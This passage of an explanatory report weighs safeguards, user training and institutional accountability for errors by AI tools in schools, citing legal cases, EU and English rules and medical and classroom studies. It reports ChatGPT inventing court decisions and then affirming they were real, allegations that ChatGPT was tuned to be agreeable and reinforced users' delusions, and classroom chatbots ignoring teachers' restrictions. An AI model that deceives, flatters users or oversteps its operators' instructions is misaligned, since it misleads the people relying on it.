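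Their example is a professional who asks a language model whether a stream contains enough dissolved oxygen for trout. The model might confidently give a single threshold, such as 7 milligrams per litre. A trained professional knows that one number is not enough. The US Environmental Protection Agency's criteria set average and minimum levels over different periods, and these levels depend on the life stage of the fish. A state or other authority may have adopted its own standard. Someone without this knowledge would have no obvious reason to doubt the model's precise answer.

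Oerther and colleagues think that lessons in prompt writing are not enough, because they teach people to write a specification and then trust the tool. They want professionals to supervise the model throughout a session, and propose four checks, all written into its standing instructions:

- The few most important rules go at the top. One might be to label every claim as a measurement, a calculation, a cited standard or the model's own inference.
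- A rule whose violation is easy to see, such as "write in plain language", goes near the middle. If the writing stops being plain, the model may be neglecting other rules too.
- At chosen points, the user types a numbered code word, and the model should give the matching reply from the instructions. Each reply works only once, so the model cannot copy an earlier one.
- At the start, the model has to piece together a code scattered through the instructions and restate the main rules in its own words.

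Oerther and colleagues tried the opening check on four commercial AI products. Each gave the expected reply when the instructions were installed and a default response when they were not. This shows that the models could access the marked parts of the instructions at that moment, but not that the models would follow them. They cite research in which models often restated a rule correctly while breaking it. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the output is right, though failing it is a good reason to restart the session.

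They also acknowledge that products handle standing instructions differently and that results may change when a model is updated. This weakens the argument that prompting techniques transfer. Knowledge of a subject, such as what trout need, should stay useful for much longer than a prompting technique such as using code words.

The argument from duty wrongly infers that people who must answer for work can also control its quality. Signing the work makes someone responsible for explaining a failure, but it does not give them the knowledge to prevent one. If the signer cannot judge the work, the responsibility is only nominal, as it often is for student teachers.

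A defender of professional duty could accept this and say that student teachers should not use such tools without supervision. That is consistent, but a supervisor then has to check the work, which takes up some of the time the tool saved. The argument applies even less well to pupils, because they have no professional duty and are using the tool to learn.

### Learning to question AI

For pupils, the case for skill depends more on what schools are for. Pupils will use AI outside school and after they leave it, so they benefit from learning to question it even if the school's tools are very safe. A tool that blocks all bad answers also gives pupils no practice at spotting them. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) argues that whether generative AI helps learning depends on how students use it, and that those who take its output at face value can learn less.

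Governments and international bodies have turned this aim into lists of what people should be able to do. The latest for European schools is the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), a framework for AI literacy, meaning the knowledge, skills and attitudes that people need to use AI well. It has 19 competences in four domains:

- **Engage with AI:** recognise where AI is at work, explain how it works without treating it as human, and judge its output and effects.
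- **Create with AI:** develop ideas with it, direct it through prompts, and respect other people's work.
- **Manage AI:** decide whether a task needs AI at all, divide the work between people and AI, and monitor the results.
- **Shape AI:** test AI systems, and design or improve them.

Deciding whether to accept, revise or reject AI output is the competence closest to checking a worksheet. At the basic level, pupils compare the method their teacher taught with an AI solution to a mathematics problem. At the intermediate level, they check AI recommendations for local restaurants against other sources. At the advanced level, they test AI accounts of a historical event against trusted sources and argue for the one they would use in a report.

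Rowe (2026) explains in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that the final version, launched on 18 June 2026, added these three levels to a draft from May 2025. The final version also puts more emphasis on reflection and self-regulation, and treats a decision not to use AI as a responsible choice in some cases. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* links the framework to a media and AI literacy assessment in PISA 2029, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The assessment could eventually show how well pupils in different countries do these things.

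UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published separate AI frameworks for students and teachers in 2024. Miao (2026), who co-wrote the teachers' framework, was still presenting it in a keynote two years later. The student framework has 12 competencies, which progress from understanding AI to applying it and then to creating AI tools. It covers a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and the design of AI systems. The teachers' framework has 15 competencies and adds teaching with AI and using it for professional learning. Under both frameworks, students and teachers should understand that people remain accountable for decisions in which AI plays a part.

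Countries are also writing their own AI frameworks for education. *Egypt Launches Nationally Contextualized AI Competency Framework for Teachers Under UNESCO Partnership* (Whitehead, 2026) describes Egypt's as one of the first national frameworks of its kind. China's education ministry released a framework for pupils on 30 November 2026. It has 12 indicators covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking, and one of its aims is to foster independent thinking (Global Times, *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework*, 2026).

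*Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026), published by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, criticises the "dizzying number" of frameworks. A UNESCO institute and Shanghai Open University reviewed 38 for teachers alone. They recommended teaching AI literacy together with lesson design, using realistic examples from each subject, and trying programmes on a small scale before expanding them (Jiang, 2026). Small trials are sensible because a framework describes what people should be able to do but doesn't show that a course will teach them to do it.

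The main objection to relying on these skills is that beginners cannot easily detect errors in what they are still learning. If an AI answers that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms will find it convincing, because they would have written the same thing.

Training can help a little even here. A pupil who has learned to check whether an answer is a sensible size might notice that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so it cannot be the result of adding a positive number to 1/2. But the pupil must already know how to compare fractions. The European framework's exercises also rely on prior knowledge, since pupils check AI output against a method they have already met or a source they have reason to trust.

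In many of those exercises, the teacher also chooses the AI output that pupils examine. Schools can therefore teach pupils to find errors without giving them an error-prone tutor. A class could use a restricted tutor to learn fractions, then spend another lesson finding mistakes in worksheets the teacher selected. The weakness is that pupils in the second lesson know there are mistakes to find, whereas people often stop looking when a tool is usually right.

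## The case for holding institutions answerable

Safeguards let some bad output through, and trained users miss some of it. People who hold the third view want an identifiable maker, vendor, school or employer to answer for those failures. They see safeguards and training as two ways to reduce them, and mostly let the answerable institution choose between the two.

The argument is partly about incentives and partly about fairness. A college that must explain and correct every faulty worksheet has a reason to find out whether a better filter or a day's training would prevent more of them, and it can change its approach as the tools change. A parent with a complaint cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model, the system prompt or the teacher's check, and it would be unfair to expect them to.

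### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation for being sound, rather than protecting a human.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when it needed to come down, and the plane stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated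 on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

The rules made it easy to blame the pilots. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for an aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the computer controls. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

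Like the pilots, the student teacher who checked Aila's fractions worksheet can be seen as the only one who failed. Whether the student teacher is a crumple zone depends on having had the time, knowledge and authority to catch the mistake, not just on being the last person to handle the worksheet. The pilots had less than five minutes and misleading alarms, while the student teacher can take all evening and has the whole sum on the page. But a student teacher who is unsure about fractions lacks at least the knowledge.

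Elish wrote about how the press and the public, mainly in America, assign blame, and left legal liability aside. The cases are famous accidents that illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often it happens.

### The problem of many hands

Elish also draws on Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described four barriers to answerability in computing. One was the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible when it fails. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that several programmers and executives helped make. A software error caused it to give massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s.

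The problem of many hands also applies to the fractions worksheet, because OpenAI, Oak's staff and the student teacher can each truthfully say that somebody else could have stopped the error.

The Therac-25 technicians, however, did not become a crumple zone. Their only sign that the machine had malfunctioned was patients' reports of pain, and the lawsuits went against the manufacturer. Elish thinks timing helped, because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already put the fault with the manufacturer. This suggests that records protect operators, since it is harder to blame them when a log shows what the software did.

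When many parties contribute to a harm, lawyers and regulators often choose one to answer to the injured person and let it settle with the others afterwards. That party should be easy to find and able to get the system changed, even if it is not the one most at fault.

### Whether software can answer for itself

Nissenbaum also listed the habit of blaming the computer as a barrier to accountability. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable instead, because machines cannot be accountable in ways that serve justice and the public good.

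Courts hold companies to account even though companies are not human, so not being human is not enough to rule out holding an AI system answerable. But a company has money to lose, records that a court can demand and directors who can change what it does. A legislature could give an AI system something similar, perhaps by requiring an insurance fund in its name. The money would still come from the people who built or used the system, though, and they would still have to repair it. Making the software answerable could also give its owner an excuse to avoid responsibility.

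Air Canada came close to using this excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought flights for $1,630.36, applied for the reduction within days and did not get the refund.

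Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website less reliable than another. The airline also controlled the chatbot, since an employee who admitted that its words were misleading said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

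Moffatt received $812.02, including interest and fees. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might therefore escape liability. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a better-prepared company might also do better. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

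### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have held lawyers responsible for AI errors in their filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and it invented several court decisions. When he asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. A colleague signed the filing without checking them. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them. The judge did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Courts have since punished other lawyers for citing cases that AI tools invented.

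Moffatt and the lawyers both believed a chatbot, but only the lawyers had to answer for it. One reason is that lawyers can look up a case in a legal database and have a professional duty to do so, even if they buy AI research tools made for lawyers, which still produce some errors. A customer has no such duty and no better source than the airline. The other reason is that the lawyers presented ChatGPT's cases to a judge, whereas Air Canada presented its chatbot's advice to Moffatt. In both cases, the party that passed the output to an outsider as its own had to answer to that outsider.

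By the same reasoning, a school that gives pupils a faulty worksheet should answer to their parents, whichever tool produced it. The law firm's share of the fine is also a useful precedent for schools, because the firm was held responsible along with the people who made the mistake. Neither case settles what the AI's developer owes to the people who deployed it.

### Safety standards in England

England's Department for Education sets standards for AI products in schools and colleges in *Generative AI*, which was last updated on 19 January 2026 and is mainly for developers and suppliers. Some of these standards can be met only by a company further up the supply chain, such as the model's developer, but the supplier that deals directly with the school is responsible for assuring that they are met. A school with a complaint about its AI tutor can therefore go to the firm that sold it, even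 if the fault began with the model.

The standards for products that pupils use include the following:

- The product should reliably keep harmful content from pupils throughout a conversation, on any device, across several languages and despite common misspellings. Its filters should suit pupils' ages and needs.
- It should record prompts and replies, and alert staff if a pupil looks for harmful material or writes something that suggests a safeguarding problem. The supplier should confirm contact details for the school's safeguarding lead before the product goes live.
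- Suppliers should test it with a realistic range of users, including children, and test every new version or model before release.
- A tutor should begin with hints, and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt.

Suppliers also need a risk assessment and a formal complaints procedure. Some of the standards, such as the one on contact details, are precise enough for a school to check. But the filtering standard sets no maximum bypass rate, so a school and a supplier could easily disagree about whether a filter is reliable enough. The standards are guidance, and get most of their legal force from overlapping laws, such as data protection law.

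The standards offer little help with the wrong sum. Those on filtering and monitoring do not apply to Aila because it is a tool for teachers. The closest standards that do apply are that a product should "consistently perform as intended" and should not show unjustified confidence.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it professionally. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned and detecting cheating in exams. A tool that only drafts worksheets for a teacher is probably not high-risk.

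The provider of a high-risk system must document it, manage its quality and indicate how people should oversee it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A school that deployed such a system would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the school had reason to think the system posed a risk, it would have to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

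Article 26 would also require the school to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This directly remedies the crumple zone. The OECD wants human judgement to remain in charge of high-stakes decisions in education, but a person who lacks the power to stop a system can only take the blame for it. The school could not comply by naming a junior teacher without that power.

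These duties do not bind schools yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in July 2026 by amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They will apply to high-risk uses in education from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline of the law, *AI Act*.

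The amended Act also covers cases where more than one organisation shapes a system. An organisation that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then give it documentation, information about known faults and technical access, unless that provider had clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A college that set up a general chatbot to mark exams could therefore take on the provider's duties without any help from the original provider.

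The amendments weakened the duty to train staff. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" it, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on small ones. The change makes it harder to hold a school answerable for a teacher's lack of skill, at least until Article 26 applies to the people who oversee high-risk systems.

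The clearest division of duties is in a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and it has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent them, allowing for foreseeable misuse. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, and is not responsible for accidental images or for the provider's missing safeguards. Legislators could hold each party responsible for what it controls because they could define the forbidden output fairly precisely, which would be much harder for a misleading explanation of fractions.

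### Suing the maker

When a teenager uses ChatGPT at home, there is no school to hold responsible. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Florida had already sued in June.

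OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for young people that many other AI products lack. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and parental controls.

The states' suits against OpenAI rest on the design view, because the states blame features that the company chose. The suits also involve users who are badly placed to check the output, since a person with a delusion is unlikely to notice that a chatbot is reinforcing it. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). If they win, holding OpenAI answerable would lead directly to changes in design.

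*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the lawsuits followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Such cases can be expensive, but the courts have yet to decide whether the allegations against OpenAI are true.

### Contracts with schools

An institution can become a crumple zone too if it has to answer for a model it does not govern. Tuguldur and Sonpatki complained about this lack of control. A contract can, however, pass some of the burden back to the vendor.

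In September 2026, Microsoft adopted ten safety and privacy standards from the American Federation of Teachers, a union. School districts can add these standards to their contracts. Keierleber (2026), in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, reports that the standards ban training AI models on students' or teachers' data and ban companion chatbots that encourage emotional attachment. Microsoft must report a data breach within 72 hours. If it breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages. On 2 December, Microsoft added a guide for parents that explains in plain language how schools use its AI tools and what controls teachers have. Anthropic has also adopted the standards.

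These terms are stronger than most companies' promises about AI because a district can enforce them. But they protect only the districts that sign, and Microsoft says about two dozen have expressed interest, out of more than 13,000 in the country. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns against AI in classrooms, called them "a giant nothingburger" that did not properly address AI's effects on learning and well-being. She has a point about learning, because the terms Keierleber describes are mostly about data and emotional attachment. A tutor could teach fractions badly without breaking any of them.

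Many districts also lack the expertise to judge a vendor's claims or negotiate a good contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) therefore proposes that states and the US Department of Education do more of this work. It has six proposals:

1. Each state sets rules for buying AI for schools.
2. High-risk systems need an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of whom a system might harm and how.
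3. Schools make little or no use of predictive policing and similar tools from law enforcement.
4. Schools keep monitoring systems after buying them, and respond to incidents.
5. States give districts technical help and hold vendors accountable.
6. Superintendents and senior administrators receive training.

The memo gives the example of an AI security camera in a Baltimore County school that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. No teacher's prompt could have prevented that, and the pupils had no say in whether the school used the camera. Only the vendor and the officials who bought it could have acted. Purchasing rules apply to both before any harm occurs, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. The sixth proposal is a form of user training for the people who choose the tools.

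### Withholding the tool

An institution that expects to answer for a tool can also decide not to provide it. In September 2026, New York City, the largest school district in the United States, announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for elementary and middle school students. Los Angeles, the second largest, then announced sweeping restrictions for students of all ages. Withholding a tool is elimination in the hierarchy of controls, and it suits a district that cannot yet tell good tools from bad ones.

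It eliminates the hazard only at school, however, because pupils can still use a general chatbot at home. A district may also depend too heavily on a vendor to refuse its AI, and it then answers to parents for a choice the vendor partly made. Keierleber reports that Google said districts that opted out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine, and that 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

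### Who answers for which failure

| Regime | Failure | Who answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| English product standards | A pupil's tool lets harmful content through, or nobody tested a new model | The supplier dealing with the school | Guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Poor design or documentation | The provider | From December 2027 in education |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Use against instructions or without competent oversight | The deployer, such as a school | From December 2027 in education |
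| EU AI Act, AI literacy | No effort to support staff's AI literacy | Provider and deployer, each for its own staff | In force |
| EU ban on intimate images | Missing safeguards | The provider | In force |
| EU ban on intimate images | Deliberate misuse | The deployer | In force |
| Air Canada ruling | False advice to a customer | The company running the chatbot | Decided in 2024 |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Invented cases in a court filing | The lawyers and their firm | Decided in 2023 |
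| US states' suits | Harmful conversations with ChatGPT | OpenAI, if the states win | Undecided |
| American Federation of Teachers standards | Misuse of pupils' data | The vendor | Only where a contract includes them |

None of these regimes clearly covers the fractions worksheet. The reasoning in the Air Canada case suggests that the school would be responsible, but a pupil who learns a wrong sum has lost no money and is unlikely to sue. Moffatt had screenshots to prove the mistake and still spent about 15 months recovering a few hundred dollars, while most families would never know that a worksheet was wrong.

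The argument from incentives is weaker for small errors that nobody reports. Answerability gives institutions a strong reason to prevent scandals and expensive mistakes, but a much weaker one to prevent these small errors, even if they do more harm in total. A school that wants to answer for them has to look for them, for example by having a mathematics teacher check a sample of AI worksheets each term and report the errors to the supplier.

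## Does user skill reduce errors?

The case for trained users depends on people noticing errors and telling the tool what it needs to know. A mathematics teacher who checks a sample of AI worksheets, for example, can report only the errors they notice. Some of the best tests of both skills come from medicine, where doctors can agree on the right answer before anyone consults a chatbot.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

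In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to handle as if at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had already agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the plausible conditions. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

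When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than these users, with odds 1.76 times as high, which works out to nearly half of its answers. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

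Some of the models' knowledge was lost during the conversations, and more was lost when users gave their final answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In a close reading of 30 conversations, 16 users began with incomplete information, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. A relevant condition then appeared in only about a third of final answers, about half as often as in the conversations. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users finally listed, so users were not much better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

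A course in prompt writing might reduce the first loss. The second, larger one is harder to reduce through training, because choosing between three plausible illnesses takes medical knowledge. Some failures had little to do with the user. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

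A few participants checked the chatbot's advice cleverly. One seems to have held back some symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them. But another participant trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident".

Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and all three models are far behind current ones. Newer models may well ask better questions and give steadier advice. The study shows how much room there is for skill to help, but it had no trained group, so it didn't measure how much a course would help. The researchers want medical chatbots to interview patients as doctors do, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. That would use design to make up for a lack of user skill, much as GenAITEd Ghana's agents do when they ask questions before answering.

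The researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated users would therefore have overestimated how well it worked for real people.

### Doctors after a course on AI

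Two randomised trials in Pakistan tested doctors who had already taken a course on AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use a language model. Experts scored their reasoning without knowing who had used the model. Among the 58 who finished, the doctors with the model averaged 71.4% and the others 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

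The trial measured the effect of having the model, which was large. Every doctor had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have gained just as much. The researchers conclude that the result underscores a "critical need for AI education", but their design could not test this. Bean and colleagues cite earlier work in which access to a model did not improve doctors' reasoning. Training could explain why the results differ, but so could differences in the doctors, cases or models.

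*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what trained doctors do when a language model's advice is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with suggestions from GPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. Half the doctors received unaltered suggestions, and for the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

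About 70% of the participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

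These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half the cases in the second group came with good suggestions. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the cases with planted errors.

So the doctors still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice made doctors do worse than they would have done alone. The planted errors were also unusually frequent, so a doctor who found one early had good reason to distrust the rest of the advice.

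### Too much trust and too little

The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial followed bad suggestions. In the other trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so the doctors seem to have missed good suggestions. They may have overruled correct ones or, like the British public, asked for help in a way that did not get the most out of the model. Medical Economics reports a similar finding from a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and medical AI did no better than the AI alone.

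A course that teaches people to be suspicious of a tool can lower their accuracy, which makes training harder to design. Suppose a tool gives the right diagnosis in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor who accepts every suggestion gets 90 right. After a course, the doctor corrects half of the ten errors, but also rejects one in ten of the correct suggestions and gets those cases wrong. That leaves 81 + 5 = 86 right, four fewer than before. If the tool were right in only 60 cases, the same habits would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 60 to 54 + 20 = 74.

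Training that helps people use a weak tool can therefore do harm when the tool is strong. People need a sense of which suggestions to doubt, and that comes largely from knowing the subject.

### How to tell whether training works

A course could improve people's prompts, their ability to detect errors, or only their confidence. The Pakistani trials do not show which, because they gave everyone the training and randomised access to a model or the quality of its advice. Comparing people before and after a course doesn't isolate its effect either if they can use AI only in the second test, since the tool alone could raise their scores.

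A fair test would randomly assign people to take a training course now or later, then give everyone the same tool with some planted errors. Researchers could score the prompts, count the errors each group caught and the correct answers it rejected, and ask people how confident they were. If the trained group were more confident but caught no more errors, the course would have made things worse. A second test some months later, on a different model, would show whether the skill lasts and carries over.

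Users' confidence should be measured separately from their skill because experience alone can raise confidence. In a British trial of an AI tutor, 17 human tutors supervised the AI for seven weeks. They rated their comfort with AI tools at 3.4 out of 5 beforehand and 3.9 afterwards, but nobody tested whether they had become better at spotting its mistakes.

### What teachers write when they configure a chatbot

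A schoolteacher who sets up a chatbot uses prompting skill on behalf of a whole class, as do the lecturers who configure agents in GenAITEd Ghana. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* examined 94 sets of instructions written by schoolteachers in Washington state during a seven-week programme. The programme included two weeks of guided practice, with feedback from colleagues and advice from the researchers.

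The teachers described the task in detail in about 81% of their prompts, and in 64% they told the chatbot when the task was finished. But only 29.8% of the prompts explicitly restricted the chatbot's behaviour, and none contained more than one type of restriction. Apart from the ban on direct answers, the most common restriction was a respectful tone, in 9.8% of prompts. One prompt mentioned academic integrity and none mentioned privacy. Only 5.4% required pupils to attempt a problem before getting help.

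This doesn't prove that the teachers lacked skill. They knew that the platform already discouraged direct answers and that their districts had privacy agreements with it. Leaving such rules to the platform is sensible, provided they work.

The safeguards worked only partly. The chatbot gave a final answer in 16.2% of conversations where the teacher had not repeated the ban on direct answers, and in 7.7% where the teacher had. It also gave the answer more often when pupils asked for it outright (26.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% otherwise).

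The extra sentence may not have caused the drop from 16.2% to 7.7%, because teachers chose whether to include it, and those who did may have set different kinds of task. If it did cause the drop, it is one of the easiest improvements available. Differences in task may also explain why, in the same study, pupils fell further short of the intended level of thinking when the prompt told the chatbot to make them explain their reasoning. The researchers doubt that the instruction did any harm and think teachers used it for harder tasks.

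Even if the extra sentence works, teachers may not need training to write it, because the platform could add it to every prompt where the teacher wants only hints.

### How teachers' instructions fail in use

Good instructions help only if the model follows them. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collects conversations with chatbots that university and college educators built as part of a nine-week online course on AI in education. They used Playlab, a nonprofit platform where the builder writes instructions in plain language. The full collection has 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots, including the educators' own tests. The failure analysis covers the 900 conversations that 35 deployed chatbots had with their intended users, who were all adults and mostly students.

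They compared each conversation with the instructions behind it and looked for 29 kinds of failure. The main results, as shares of the 900 conversations, were:

- **Skipped steps (53.8%):** the chatbot left out something the teacher required, such as an opening check-in or a closing summary.
- **No introduction (33.4%):** it did not explain what it could do.
- **Too much information (27.1%):** for example, it might answer "what is a variable?" with 600 words and six new terms.
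- **Too many questions (21.1%):** it asked several at once, and the student answered one at most.
- **Breached restrictions (16.6%):** it did something the teacher had forbidden, such as writing the student's essay.
- **Incorrect content (10.1%):** it got a fact or calculation wrong, or misgraded an answer.
- **Early answers (8.6%):** it gave a full solution before the student had tried, although the teacher wanted guided help.

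Skipped steps were more than five times as common as incorrect content. Most of these teachers had written down what they wanted, often at length, and the typical deployed chatbot had 500 words of instructions. Their requirements were limits set by instruction, and the model often failed to follow them. When the researchers exported the data, most deployed chatbots ran on Claude models and the rest on GPT models, so the problem was not confined to one company's models.

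Many educators had tested their chatbots. For the chatbots that were deployed, 60% of the builders' own conversations took place before the first student arrived. But builders' conversations lasted a median of 1.3 minutes, compared with 3.2 for students, and a short test may end before the point where the chatbot skips a step. A course could easily teach educators to run longer tests and respond as a student would.

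The headline figure counts conversations with at least one skipped step, not the share of all steps that chatbots skipped. Some steps may also be missing because students left early. 28% of the conversations ended after a single exchange, before most chatbots could reach a closing summary.

The five busiest chatbots also account for 56.4% of the conversations. One physics tutor gave early answers in about 54% of its 113 conversations, and those roughly 61 conversations make up four fifths of all the early answers in the collection. Rewriting the instructions that one teacher gave this chatbot might reduce early answers more than training everyone else would.

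An AI judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, coded most of the conversations. Two researchers first coded 45 by hand, with an agreement of 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they resolved their disagreements, the judge's agreement with their final codes was 0.85. That is good overall, but 45 conversations provide little evidence about the judge's accuracy on the rarer failures.

### A wrapper written by specialists

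Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the six most common failures with a wrapper, a set of instructions and steps that runs around a teacher's chatbot and leaves the teacher's own text unchanged. It works in three stages:

1. Before any conversation, a model reads the teacher's instructions and lists what the student has to do. It supports each item with an exact quotation, and software checks that the quotation really appears in the instructions.
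2. The chatbot introduces itself before the student types anything.
3. For every reply, the model receives the teacher's instructions, the list, the conversation so far and six extra instructions, one for each targeted failure.

The researchers recruited 200 American college students online and randomly assigned them to one of ten chatbots, with or without the wrapper. Each student read a short scenario, played the chatbot's intended user and chatted for at least three minutes. Conversations averaged 1.406 of the six targeted failures with the teacher's instructions alone and 0.489 with the wrapper, 65.2% fewer. The share of conversations with at least one failure of any kind fell from 84.7% to 55.7%.

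| Failure | Targeted? | Teacher's instructions alone | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | Yes | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Too much information | Yes | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Too many questions | Yes | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Breached a restriction | Yes | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | Yes | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| No introduction | Yes | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Kept guiding when the student needed an answer | No | 17.5% | 0.8% |
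| Gave the full answer too early | No | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The experiment is evidence for prompting skill as much as for design. The teachers and students did nothing differently, but the wrapper is mostly prompt text. No separate checker reads replies before students see them, and no software blocks bad ones. Specialists who had studied 900 conversations wrote instructions that greatly improved on the teachers' own. This suggests that not every user needs the skill, since a platform can employ a few people who have it and apply their work to every chatbot.

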